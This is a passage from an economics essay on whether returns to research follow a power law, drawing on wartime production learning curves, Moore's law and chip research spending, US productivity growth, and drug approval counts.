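Peacetime data also suffer from reverse causation, since lower prices raise sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, illustrate this with a model of Nordhaus's. Suppose experience has no effect on cost, cost falls by 5% a year for other reasons, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by 3%. Sales then grow by about 15% a year, and cumulative production soon grows at the same rate. Plotting cost against cumulative production gives an exponent of 5/15, or 0.33. That is a learning rate of 21%, almost the same as in the aircraft example, even though experience has no effect on cost in this model.

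The Second World War largely removed this problem, because the United States ordered weapons according to military need. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The criteria for placing contracts included price in 1940, but the War Production Board's three criteria of March 1942 did not. A review board that the War Department appointed in 1943 noted that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Cost still had some influence on orders, but far less than in an ordinary market. For example, the government might favour the cheaper of two similar aircraft or return to an efficient supplier.

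Wartime production also rose and fell too abruptly to resemble an exponential. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The working hours per car kept falling after the peak, and they form a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales. This favours cumulative production over the current production rate as the explanation for the fall, though the passage of time could still be responsible.

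To separate experience from time, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of data:

- **Labour hours:** monthly hours of work per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 previously unpublished series from Ford's archives.
- **Unit costs:** one early and one late wartime cost for each of 523 military products, taken mostly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
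- **Contract prices:** monthly price indices for branches of the War Department from January 1942 to August 1945.

For the unit costs and contract prices, they also had to estimate manufacturers' prewar experience. American industry had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so they credited each model with prior experience equal to 20% of its wartime production.

Their main regression is

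change in log cost = α + β × change in log experience.

The term α is the same for every product and measures the monthly fall in cost that occurs regardless of how many units of that product the factories make. The second term measures the effect of the product's own experience. In the labour-hours data, experience grew by 20.1% a month and β was −0.217, so experience accounts for a fall of about 4.4% a month. The time trend accounts for another 2.2%, a third of the observed 6.6% fall.

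| Data | Fall in cost per month | Fall per doubling of experience, ignoring time | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of fall due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Once they allowed for both, monthly output had almost no effect, so economies of scale do not seem to explain the result.

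The labour-hours result is the most robust. It barely changes when each product has its own time trend. In the contract prices, the estimated effect of experience disappears when these trends are added, but the new estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original one. The results also depend on guesses about pre-war experience. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tried many alternative guesses, which often gave time a larger role, but they found that time's share could exceed about 70% only under implausible assumptions.

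The other half of the decline is labelled the "time trend", which is slightly misleading. In the labour-hours data it is a fall of about 23% a year, much faster than the long-run decline in solar panel prices. It seems unlikely that ordinary scientific progress cut the work needed to build a bomber that quickly. Manufacturers were installing new machinery, and federal research spending was growing very fast. If these efforts helped most products at once, the regression would attribute their effect to time. The finding is therefore that about half of the decline did not depend on a product's own experience, though that half may still have required effort.

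The factories' products also changed little. The design of Boeing's B-17 bomber, for example, was nearly fixed after the first 134 of almost 7,000 aircraft. Wartime production is therefore better evidence about making the same product more cheaply than about inventing better ones.

### The view that progress depends on time

Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues think that each technology improves exponentially with time over the long run. They think the rate depends on the nature of the technology, not on how much research or production goes into it.

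This does not mean that technology improves by itself, since Singh and colleagues say their time trend includes the effects of science, larger-scale production and ideas from other technologies. In Basnet and Magee's model, inventors recombine ideas from a common stock. Their example is the Wright brothers, who got the idea of actively controlling an aircraft from riding bicycles, and a way to do it from watching birds. If most advances come from ideas borrowed like this, a field can keep improving quickly while its own research effort stays flat, much as in Evenson and Kislev's model of applied research.

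Several kinds of evidence support Magee and colleagues. The long-run performance of about 30 technologies follows exponential trends, and different measures of the same technology improve at about the same rate. Farmer and Lafond found that costs behave like a random walk around such a trend. An earlier finding was that some technologies kept to their exponential trend without exponential growth in patents. Across the fields whose improvement rates Singh and colleagues estimated, the number of patents in a field had little to do with how fast it improved.

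The evidence on field size is weaker than it looks. Under a power law, the pace of improvement depends on how fast input grows, not on its size, so Eth would also expect field size to matter little. In addition, most of the improvement rates were estimated from patent citations rather than measured directly.

The finding about patent growth is a more serious challenge because it concerns the growth of input. The usual defence is that patents are an unreliable measure of research. This is reasonable, but it also weakens patent counts as evidence for the power law.

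The wartime result counts against the strong version of the view, in which effort has no effect. If cost depended only on time, β would be zero. Instead, costs fell faster for products whose cumulative production grew faster, at a time when price had little influence on orders. In the labour-hours data, growth in cumulative production accounts for about two-thirds of the decline. Singh and colleagues cite the wartime study and accept that experience contributed about half.

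A weaker version could still be true, in which effort can speed up progress for a few years but outside knowledge sets the pace over decades. The war was too short to test this. The large time trend fits this version fairly well, although wartime investment may also explain the trend. If the weaker version is right, attributing all of a field's progress to its own input overestimates r.

### Learning by doing or deliberate research

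A popular explanation for the experience curve is learning by doing, in which workers and managers get better at a task by repeating it. Wright, however, avoided calling his result a learning curve and offered three possible explanations for it, as Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*.

People learn by repetition. In laboratory experiments, they read inverted text faster as they practise, and because the experimenter decides how much practice they get, it is clear that practice causes the improvement. The effect of practice is harder to isolate in factories, where production grows alongside machinery, research and better management. American yards mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War, and a well-known 1965 study by Leonard Rapping attributed the ships' falling labour cost to learning. In 2001, Peter Thompson used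 better data on the yards' equipment and found that investment in equipment explained most of the improvement, so the earlier estimates had greatly overstated learning.

Research can produce an experience curve too. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a 2000 study by Gavin Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen of a large chemical manufacturer. Costs fell most closely in line with cumulative production for products whose manufacturing process had been the subject of specific research projects at the company. This is probably because a company gains more from making a product cheaper if it expects to sell a lot of it. High production then leads to research, which lowers the cost, so the curve would look the same even if the workers on the production line had learned nothing.

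Magee and Jeffrey Funk studied technologies before they went on sale. They found substantial improvement even with little or no production to learn from, so research must have been responsible for most of this early progress. Research might also explain much of the later progress, but once production begins, its effects are again difficult to separate from those of research.

Including research in the regression does not always help. In a 2007 study of renewable energy technologies, Patrik Söderholm and Thomas Sundqvist found that a time trend tended to absorb the effect of research while leaving the effect of experience fairly stable. The same may have happened in the wartime data. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer could not find monthly research spending for each product, and they acknowledge that research could have inflated their estimates for both experience and time. They doubt that it inflated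 them much, because military research mostly aimed at better weapons, which can cost more to make. Similarly, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues found that Indian firms' unit costs in research-intensive industries tended to rise with experience, perhaps because quality was rising too.

Whether practice or research lowers costs matters a great deal for policy, though it may not matter for forecasting as long as the two keep growing together. Suppose a government doubles orders for solar panels but manufacturers do not expand their research. If the experience curve reflects learning by doing, costs should fall by the usual 20% or so. If it mostly reflects research, they should fall by less, and the government might do better to fund laboratories directly. The same uncertainty affects any estimate of the returns to research that relies on experience curves, including part of Eth and Davidson's evidence,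 because b measures the combined effect of production and whatever usually accompanies it.

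## Computer chips

Economists can measure research spending on computer chips itself, instead of using production as a stand-in. Eth and Davidson point out that spending on transistor research rose exponentially alongside production, which makes transistors better evidence for the power law than most products with an experience curve. Moore's law originally described the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast in 1965 that this number would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years.

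### The research behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared Moore's law with the research effort behind it from 1971 to 2014. They measured output as growth in transistor density, which they took to be a steady 35% a year. They measured input as the total research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment around the world. They included early leaders such as Fairchild because leaving them out would have exaggerated the growth in research spending. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971.

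They then divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with a degree to get the number of graduates the money could have hired. If a budget triples while graduate pay doubles, research effort has risen by half. The adjustment matters because they wanted to know whether a constant number of people can sustain exponential growth, and a budget in dollars rises with wages even when nobody new joins. It also partly accounts for talent, since less able researchers usually earn less and so add less to the total.

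Research effort measured this way rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Density kept growing at a steady rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. If productivity had not fallen, density would have been growing 18 times as fast by the end.

The returns to research are the ratio of the two growth rates:

r = 35 / 6.8 ≈ 5.

Bloom and colleagues report the inverse of r, a β of 0.2, which means that each doubling of density makes the next only about 15% harder. Chip research has still become much less productive, because density has doubled so many times. This β is the smallest of all their cases. For corn yields they estimate 4.5 or 7.2, depending on which research they count, so r is about 0.2 or less.

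The Jones law of motion can be used to estimate roughly what the extra researchers achieved. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, with β = 0.2 and λ = 1, density after t years would have been (1 + 0.07t)^5 times its starting value. By 2014 it would have risen about 1,000-fold and been growing by 9% a year. With steady growth of 35% a year, it rises about three million-fold over the same period.

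The table shows r under several of Bloom and colleagues' alternative counts of research. Each value is 35% divided by the growth in effort under that count.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Each firm's spending, scaled by the share of its patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| All spending by chip specialists, with less weight on conglomerates and newer firms in other kinds of chip | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
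| Intel only, scaled by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is probably the least informative, because Intel was a tiny company in 1971 and its growth partly reflects work moving from other firms. The other rows suggest an r between about 4.5 and 7.5.

An error in the estimate of total research spending matters less than an error in its growth rate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates worldwide spending on hardware research at about $100 billion a year, give or take a factor of ten. If the true figure had always been ten times the measured one, r would be the same, because spending would have grown at the same rate.

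Two other problems could make r too high. The first is that ideas borrowed from other fields, such as materials science, make the industry's own research look more effective than it was. Bloom and colleagues rightly note that such ideas would raise measured research productivity, so they cannot explain why it fell. The second problem is the use of graduate pay to adjust all spending, since chip designers also rely on computers, which have become much cheaper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses the same ratio of growth rates for AI research, instead subtracts the average price change of all inputs, weighted by their share of spending. Suppose research spending grows by 10% a year, wages rise by 4%, and a tenth of the money goes on computers whose price falls by 30%. Adjusting for wages alone gives 6% growth in effort, while adjusting for both wages and computer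 prices gives 9.4%, which would cut r by more than a third.

### Density and price

Users care more about how much computing they can buy than about how many transistors fit on a chip. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study of how quickly AI might automate most work, therefore measures output as computing operations per dollar. It measures input as cumulative research spending, based on Bloom and colleagues' data.

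| Period | r | Growth of computing per dollar | Growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

The long-run figure is higher than Bloom and colleagues' 5 mainly because it is based on the cost of computing rather than transistor density. Computing gets cheaper when transistors switch faster or cost less to make, as well as when more of them fit on a chip. If Davidson had used density, his r for 1970–2018 would have been about 4.4. His input also differs, since he adjusts spending for general inflation. Graduate pay has probably risen faster than prices. If so, his input grows faster than the number of researchers the money could hire, which lowers r.

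The figure of 5.2 for graphics processors, which most AI systems run on, is based on comparing one kind of chip with research across the whole industry. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, increased its research spending by 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. Using Nvidia's spending as the input instead gives an r of 2. Neither choice is clearly right, because Nvidia's designs depend on manufacturing advances that other firms paid for.

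Davidson uses 5.2 as his best estimate of current returns, but he says the true value could be lower if returns have worsened since 2008–2018. In his forecasting model, r falls towards zero as chips approach physical limits. He also asks whether a closer look at current chip technology would show that he overestimates future progress, and answers "Plausibly, but it's not obvious to me."

Even if r is 5, the lag between yearly and cumulative spending would delay the results of a larger budget. In an example from Open Philanthropy, which published a summary of Davidson's work, growth in yearly spending jumps from 5% to 17%, but cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10%. Duplicated effort could reduce the gains further. *GATE* assumes that doubling hardware research spending immediately speeds up progress by only about 10%, though it bases this loosely on data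 from a chess program.

### Did the target set the budget?

The chip industry has long treated Moore's law as a plan. From the 1990s, its trade associations published roadmaps that set out years in advance how small transistors should become and which technical problems stood in the way. Bloom and colleagues say that research programmes often treat the doubling of transistor density as a goal. If firms decided how fast chips should improve and then spent whatever was necessary, the planned rate of progress determined research spending.

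The growth rates alone are not enough to rule this out. If r is 5, 35% annual growth in density corresponds to 7% annual growth in research effort, whichever of the two the industry chose first.

If the target came first, Eth's explanation loses one of its two parts. Progress would have been steady because the industry kept to a schedule, and research spending would have grown exponentially to meet it. Such a schedule is plausible because chip makers gain little from moving faster than the firms that supply their machines and materials, and a shared plan keeps them all moving at the same pace.

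This objection does not undermine the power law itself. The firms still had to pay for each doubling, and keeping to a fixed schedule would not have required ever more researchers unless improvements were getting harder to find. A binding target might even make the estimate of r more reliable, because spending would then reflect what each improvement cost.

Reverse causation is a bigger problem if budgets simply followed sales. When Davidson wrote, the industry spent about $70 billion of its roughly $550 billion annual revenue on research. If firms habitually spend a fixed share of revenue on research, better chips raise research budgets by raising sales, whether or not the research is needed. The ratio of the growth rates would then partly measure how fast the chip market grew. Dozens of competing firms probably would not have spent so much for four decades on research that achieved little,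 but some of the increase may have been unnecessary, in which case the true r is higher than 5.

The slowdown in spending growth could help distinguish these explanations. In Davidson's figures, research spending grew by about 10% a year at first, after inflation, but by only about 4% a year between 2000 and 2020. If the target determined progress, firms that could no longer afford it would have had to abandon it. If density had instead kept growing at 35% a year regardless, r would have had to rise from about 4 before 2008 to 6.5 afterwards, so the power law's exponent would not have been constant. Bloom and colleagues cannot show which happened, since they assume that density grew at a constant rate. They argue, correctly, that any slowdown in density would only strengthen their finding about research productivity, but it would also change r.

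### What slowed, and when

Growth in the speed of individual processors slowed first. For decades, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without producing more heat per square millimetre, a method that Robert Dennard's team at IBM described in 1974. Clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. They levelled off at around 3.5 billion in the early 2000s, because very small transistors leak current and the chips became too hot. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip instead. Progress measured by clock speed therefore almost stopped, although the number of transistors was still rising.

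Growth in computing per dollar slowed from 61% a year before 2008 to 23% a year in the following decade, and growth in cumulative research slowed from 8.5% to 5.4%. With r unchanged at 7.1, the power law predicts that computing per dollar would grow by about 38% a year after 2008. Slower growth in research therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the slowdown, and declining returns would have to account for the rest. The power law is still more accurate than extrapolating the old trend, which predicts no slowdown. But Davidson calculated these rates from values for only three years (1970, 2008 and 2018), and firms may have slowed their spending because physical limits had made research less rewarding.

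Other price data cast doubt on the size of the slowdown. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a study by Byrne and colleagues in which the price of Intel's processors fell by 42% a year from 2004 to 2013, while their performance improved by 29% a year. The price figure probably already accounts for the better performance, since otherwise performance per dollar would have more than doubled every year, which is hard to believe. The fall in price alone implies growth of about 54% a year on Davidson's scale, more than twice his rate for 2008–2018. The 2023 paper also reports that the performance per dollar of graphics processors for machine learning doubled about every two years. That is 35% a year on the same scale, somewhat faster than Davidson's figure.

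Whether spending slowed depends partly on whether we include spending on factories. When Davidson wrote, chip makers were spending about $130 billion a year on factories and equipment, almost twice as much as on research. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, research spending was growing by 4–5% a year, while Davidson expected capital spending to grow by 35% a year from 2018 to 2022. Much of this capital spending paid for more chips rather than better ones. But a new generation of chips also needs new machines, so research spending alone may understate the cost of recent progress.

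Recent improvements are also harder to measure. Chips can perform AI calculations with less precise numbers, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* says has raised performance per dollar by up to another factor of ten. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Nvidia now splits AI work between processors specialised for calculation and others specialised for moving data. This leaves less of the hardware idle but doesn't change its maximum speed, so measuring maximum speed per dollar misses the gain. Both methods make chips more useful for AI without necessarily making transistors smaller.

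Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that chip technology could improve by about another six orders of magnitude, or 20 doublings, before reaching physical limits. If r stayed at 5, this would take only four more doublings of cumulative research, or about 55 years if cumulative research grew by 5% a year. It would take longer if r declined along the way, as Davidson assumes.

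Davidson expects computing per dollar to grow more slowly in the 2020s than before, because the growth of cumulative research across the industry is still falling towards 4% a year. With an r of 5.2, computing per dollar would eventually grow by about 21% a year, doubling every 3.3 years. He adds that counting only research on AI chips might instead lead to a forecast of faster growth, because cumulative research in that narrower field could plausibly grow faster in the near future than it has recently.

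## Whole economies

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century, through two world wars and the Great Depression. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and 2000–2014, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth stayed level or fell. The best-known growth theory of the early 1990s did not fit both facts.

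### Why more researchers did not bring faster growth

That theory was Paul Romer's. It starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of a car maker that wants to double its output. It needs a second factory with its own workers and machines, but it can reuse the designs it already has. New ideas can therefore keep raising income per person, whereas adding more machines per worker eventually brings little. Romer assumed that new ideas arrive in proportion both to the number of researchers, H, and to the stock of existing ideas, A:

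dA/dt = δ × H × A, so growth rate of A = δ × H,

where δ is a constant. In this model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If their number rises exponentially, growth accelerates. A 23-fold rise in research should have turned growth of 2% a year into 46%. The blogger Scott Alexander did a similar calculation and arrived at 50% a year and an average American income of $50 million.

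Romer knew that a larger stock of ideas might make new ones harder to find, but in 1990, as Fort and colleagues recall, he wrote that there was "no evidence from recent history" of this. In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that research statistics provided that evidence. He replaced A on the right-hand side with A^(1−β), which gives the Jones law of motion with λ = 1. In this model, extra researchers speed up growth only temporarily, because the better technology they produce makes further progress harder. Permanently doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^r, but growth returns to its old rate.

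Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Progress comes from research that people choose to fund, but the long-run pace of progress depends on how fast research effort grows. A permanent research subsidy makes a country richer but raises its growth rate only temporarily. In a 2018 interview, Romer said he thought Jones was right that something must offset the growing number of researchers.

In the late 1990s other economists tried to defend the idea that a fixed number of researchers can sustain steady growth. They suggested that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product might stay the same even as the total rises. Bloom and colleagues studied individual products largely to test this, and their results count against it. Crop yields rose by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, according to Asterisk, while research on them grew between 6-fold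 and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the companies in Bloom and colleagues' sample.

They also considered the opposite extreme, in which no product ever improves and all growth comes from inventing new ones. The economy as a whole should then obey Romer's equation, but the national figures don't fit it.

### The returns to research in the United States

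For the national estimate, Bloom and colleagues measured research input by spending on what the official accounts call intellectual property products. This is mostly research and development, but it also includes software, music, books and films. They adjusted the spending for graduate pay, as they did for chips. They measured output by the growth of total factor productivity.

Research productivity fell 41-fold on these measures, or 5.1% a year. The 23-fold rise in research effort accounts for most of the fall, and slower productivity growth for the remaining factor of just under two. Bloom and colleagues wrote in the version published in 2020 that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

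The 13-year figure is roughly how long research productivity took to halve, and it isn't a fixed requirement for growth. In Jones's theory, research gets harder because technology improves, so if research effort grew more slowly, technology would improve more slowly and research productivity would fall more slowly too. Doubling effort every 26 years instead of every 13 would eventually halve the growth rate.

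A rough value of r follows from the growth rates. Philippon gives average American productivity growth since the war as 1.45% a year, so

r = 1.45 / 4.3 ≈ 0.34.

This estimate is approximate because the two rates cover different periods. It means that each doubling of research raises productivity by about 27%, and that once productivity has doubled, the next 1% gain takes about eight times as much research as before. Using income per person as the output gives a higher r, about 0.47, because firms invest in more machinery as productivity rises.

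Both figures are at most a tenth of the estimate for computer chips. A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't double what the economy produces, so this gap doesn't show that chip researchers are ten times as good. The national figure also leaves out foreign research, though American firms benefit from it. If research grew faster abroad than at home, the true r is lower.

Bloom and colleagues' figures for each decade allow a crude test of whether productivity growth responds to research effort. They imply that research effort grew by about 5% a year from the 1930s to the 1980s but only about 2.5% a year after that. Fort and colleagues, using separate data, find that American firms' research spending only tripled after the late 1970s, which is about 3% a year. If r were constant, productivity growth should have been about a third lower in the 2000s than in the 1980s, after allowing for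 cumulative research's slow response to changes in effort. In Bloom and colleagues' data it was no lower. This counts somewhat against the power law, but productivity growth varies a lot from decade to decade, and it jumped in the 1990s for reasons economists still debate.

### Where the growing input came from

The American population grew by about 1.2% a year over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, which explains just over a quarter of the growth in research effort. The rest came from devoting a larger share of people and money to research, so research effort per capita rose roughly tenfold.

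The share of people who are researchers can't rise forever, because it can't exceed 100%. If it stopped rising while the population kept growing by 1.2% a year, then with an r of 0.34, productivity would grow by about 0.4% a year in the long run instead of 1.45%. If the population stopped growing too, technology would still improve, but its percentage growth rate would fall each year.

Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. He finds that American growth has exceeded its sustainable rate for more than fifty years because of rising education, a rising share of effort going into research, and better use of people's talents. None of these can continue indefinitely. He adds that their end could be offset by talented people in China and India who never had the chance to do research, by women whom past barriers kept out, and by artificial intelligence,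 which might eventually do research itself. Bringing in previously excluded people is also a one-off gain, although it could last for decades.

Jason Crawford is less worried about where the input will come from. In *Exponential growth is the baseline*, on his blog The Roots of Progress, he argues that an economy only has to reinvest a constant share of its output. If it invests 10% of its output each year and gets back 1.3 units for each unit invested, it grows by 3% a year. Research spending then grows exponentially because output does, and falling research productivity is no obstacle.

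This explains how research budgets can keep growing, but research effort can grow more slowly. Suppose a country always spends 3% of its output on research. As it gets richer, researchers' wages rise along with everyone else's, so the 3% hires the same share of the population, and the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. Crawford accepts that research needs talent as well as money, and that talent depends on population, which he expects to level off at around eleven billion by about 2100. He calls this "deeply worrying", though he is undecided on whether slower population growth has already held back technology.

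Laboratories and equipment could still grow with output even if the number of researchers did not. But reinvestment alone can sustain exponential growth only if r is at least 1, so that doubling cumulative spending at least doubles output and therefore the next research budget. If r is 0.34, doubling cumulative spending raises output by only 27%, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Crawford's example avoids this problem by assuming that the return stays at 1.3 however much the economy has already invested. Population growth is therefore the only source of exponential input that could have continued without limit, and it is already slow in most rich countries.

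### Disputes over ideas and productivity

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that whether research has become less productive depends on how an idea's contribution is defined. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014 if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but about 64,000 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also accuse Bloom and colleagues of switching definitions. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life added, because life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line, but they measure progress in crop yields in percentages, even though yields have also risen in a roughly straight line.

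Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, so they ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If exponentially growing research now produces only linear progress, exponential growth is even harder to achieve. This defends their conclusion well. Crawford goes further and thinks the result should not surprise anyone. He notes that a start-up would not worry if its percentage growth in revenue, divided by its number of employees, fell.

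However, the defence does not help Eth, because linear progress would mean logarithmic returns. Guzey and colleagues examine four main cases (chips, crops, life expectancy and American productivity) and find exponential growth only in chips.

They also argue that total factor productivity is a terrible measure of innovation. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's productivity by this measure was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Recessions and badly allocated capital affect the measure, and it barely captures free services such as Wikipedia.

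These are good reasons not to trust the second digit of r, but they do less to weaken the finding that research productivity has fallen. Research productivity could have stayed constant only if true productivity growth had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and the unrecorded benefits of the internet cannot plausibly be that large. If statisticians had missed half of all productivity growth throughout the period, r would be about 0.7.

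Research effort may be mismeasured too. Adjusting for graduate pay accounts for differences in talent only if pay reflects talent, and Guzey and colleagues argue that pay varies much less. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, the engineer who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard, only 22% more than the average male graduate. If research has expanded by hiring less talented people at similar pay, effective effort has grown more slowly than estimated, and r is higher. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who find that hiring less talented researchers does lower measured research productivity, but only temporarily.

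### Patents as a measure of ideas

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues avoid this problem by counting patents. They linked patent records to census data on all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, then studied separately how much research it takes to produce a patent and how much growth follows from one.

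According to Asterisk, the 2025 version of the study found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was 50% higher than in 1977. Firms also produced three times as many "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. When a firm doubled its research spending, its patents rose by about 20% in the late 1970s and about 39% by the mid-2010s. Among publicly traded firms alone, patents per dollar fell, which may explain why earlier studies found a decline.

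The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken either. Growth not explained by patents fell, particularly after 2002. Asterisk attributes this to weaker competition. It cites research by Decker and colleagues in which firms' own productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. Fort and colleagues are more cautious about the cause and suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's ideas.

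These results are hard to reconcile with an r of 0.34. That value corresponds to a β of about 3, and in Jones's equation any β above 1 means that each researcher produces fewer new ideas as the stock of ideas grows. Either patents are a poor count of the ideas that matter for growth, or something other than harder research has slowed growth, in which case 0.34 is too low. Fort and colleagues add that Bloom and colleagues' method can fit any data because it allows a different β for each period or industry. This criticism is fair, because a power law is useful for forecasting only if its exponent stays roughly constant.

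Even on this study's findings, research has to keep growing. Fort and colleagues relate a firm's growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock. As the stock gets larger, the same percentage growth takes more new patents every year. If patents per dollar rise by only half in four decades, most of the extra patents have to come from more research.

### Is productivity growth exponential at all?

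Philippon's *Additive Growth* studies the linear trend that Guzey and colleagues noticed, and finds that a straight line predicted American productivity after 1983 much better than an exponential did. If research grew exponentially while productivity grew linearly, dividing productivity's growth rate by research's would give an r of about 0.57 in 1947 and half that by the late 1980s. Income per person could still rise by larger amounts each year, because firms add machinery as productivity improves, but its percentage growth would tend towards zero.

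*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on LessWrong, disputes how strongly the data support the straight line. With American data since 1954, it finds a likelihood ratio of about 50 in favour of linear growth, which means the data are about 50 times as probable under the linear model as under the exponential one. But most of that advantage comes from how the models treat random fluctuations. Productivity growth has become steadier since the 1950s. A linear model with shocks of constant size fits this pattern because the shocks become smaller in percentage terms as productivity rises. The standard exponential model assumes that percentage shocks stay equally large.

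When the post lets the size of the shocks change over time in both models, the ratio falls to 1.56, which gives linear growth a 61% chance if the two models start out equally likely. The exponential model does far better on British data going back to the 1200s, with changes of trend allowed at the dates Philippon proposes. The calculated ratio is 3,742 to 1 in its favor, though the post warns that a number this large probably reflects some failure in the fitting.

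Callum Jones and colleagues have since run a similar check, allowing the size of shocks to change three times in each model. The evidence from American data still almost entirely favoured additive growth. Their result probably differs from the post's because they compared forecasts ten years ahead, while the post compared forecasts for the next year, when a straight line and a gentle exponential predict nearly the same thing. Jones and colleagues estimate that, with growth of 2% and typical measurement noise, the two forecasts take about ten years to separate clearly. Their test is therefore more informative about the decades since the war, though they say they could not rule out a curve somewhere between a straight line and an exponential. The British data are better evidence about the longer run, and they suggest that growth has not been linear over centuries.

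Jones and colleagues acknowledge that additive growth does not explain why progress has not sped up despite so much more research. They suggest that a β close to 1 fits the national data. With β = 1, a constant number of researchers would produce linear growth in productivity. But the number of researchers has risen many-fold, so β would have to be above 1 for productivity to grow linearly.

In all of these tests, the exponential model extrapolated from past productivity alone, without any data on research. A forecaster who believed in the power law would have seen research effort growing more slowly after the 1980s and predicted slower productivity growth. The tests are strong evidence against productivity growth at a constant percentage rate since the war, but a power law with slower growth in research effort could also produce a curve close to the straight line. Distinguishing between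 them would require forecasting productivity from research spending and comparing that forecast's accuracy with the straight line's over the same decades.

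## Drug approvals, chess and weather forecasts

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that first-rate scientific discoveries had also accumulated at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially. He concluded that the number of such discoveries grows as the logarithm of resources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher (1928—)* states the rule in terms of knowledge, which grows only linearly when information grows exponentially.

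Rescher's conclusion follows from the two trends alone. Let F be the number of first-rate discoveries and R the cumulative resources, with F = F₀ + bt and R = R₀ × e^(gt). The substitution that Sahal made for two exponential trends then gives

F = F₀ + (b/g) × ln(R/R₀).

As with Sahal's power law, this holds whether or not the resources produced the discoveries. Cotton-Barratt derived logarithmic returns from a model of research before he knew of Rescher's work. He notes that Rescher instead inferred the law from the trends. Rescher also proposed a cause, the limits of scientific instruments, but Cotton-Barratt thinks it applies only to fairly restricted fields.

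The result also depends on what counts as first-rate. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Rescher held in a later book that growth slows as the standard of quality rises. Suppose the papers in a field increase from 10,000 to a million. If the number of good papers is the square root of the total, it rises from 100 to 1,000, and it still grows exponentially if the total does. If the number of first-rate papers follows the logarithm of the total, it rises by only half. The standard may also be relative. If historians pick the best few discoveries of each decade, their list will grow linearly however fast science advances.

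### New medicines

Drug approvals are easier to count than first-rate discoveries. The FDA, the American drug regulator, approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, close to its average for the previous few years and above its average of 38 a year since 2007. BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026) gives 50 for 2024 and 55 for 2023.

If Cotton-Barratt is right that drug research has logarithmic returns, the number of approvals each year should stay steady as long as research grows exponentially. But he gives no growth rate for research spending, and he is unsure that a shortage of easy discoveries is the whole explanation. The recent figures fit only approximately. They work out to about 35 approvals a year between 2007 and 2020, so the yearly number has since risen by about a third. That is still slow growth, since yearly approvals would have more than doubled if they had grown by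 5% a year since 2007.

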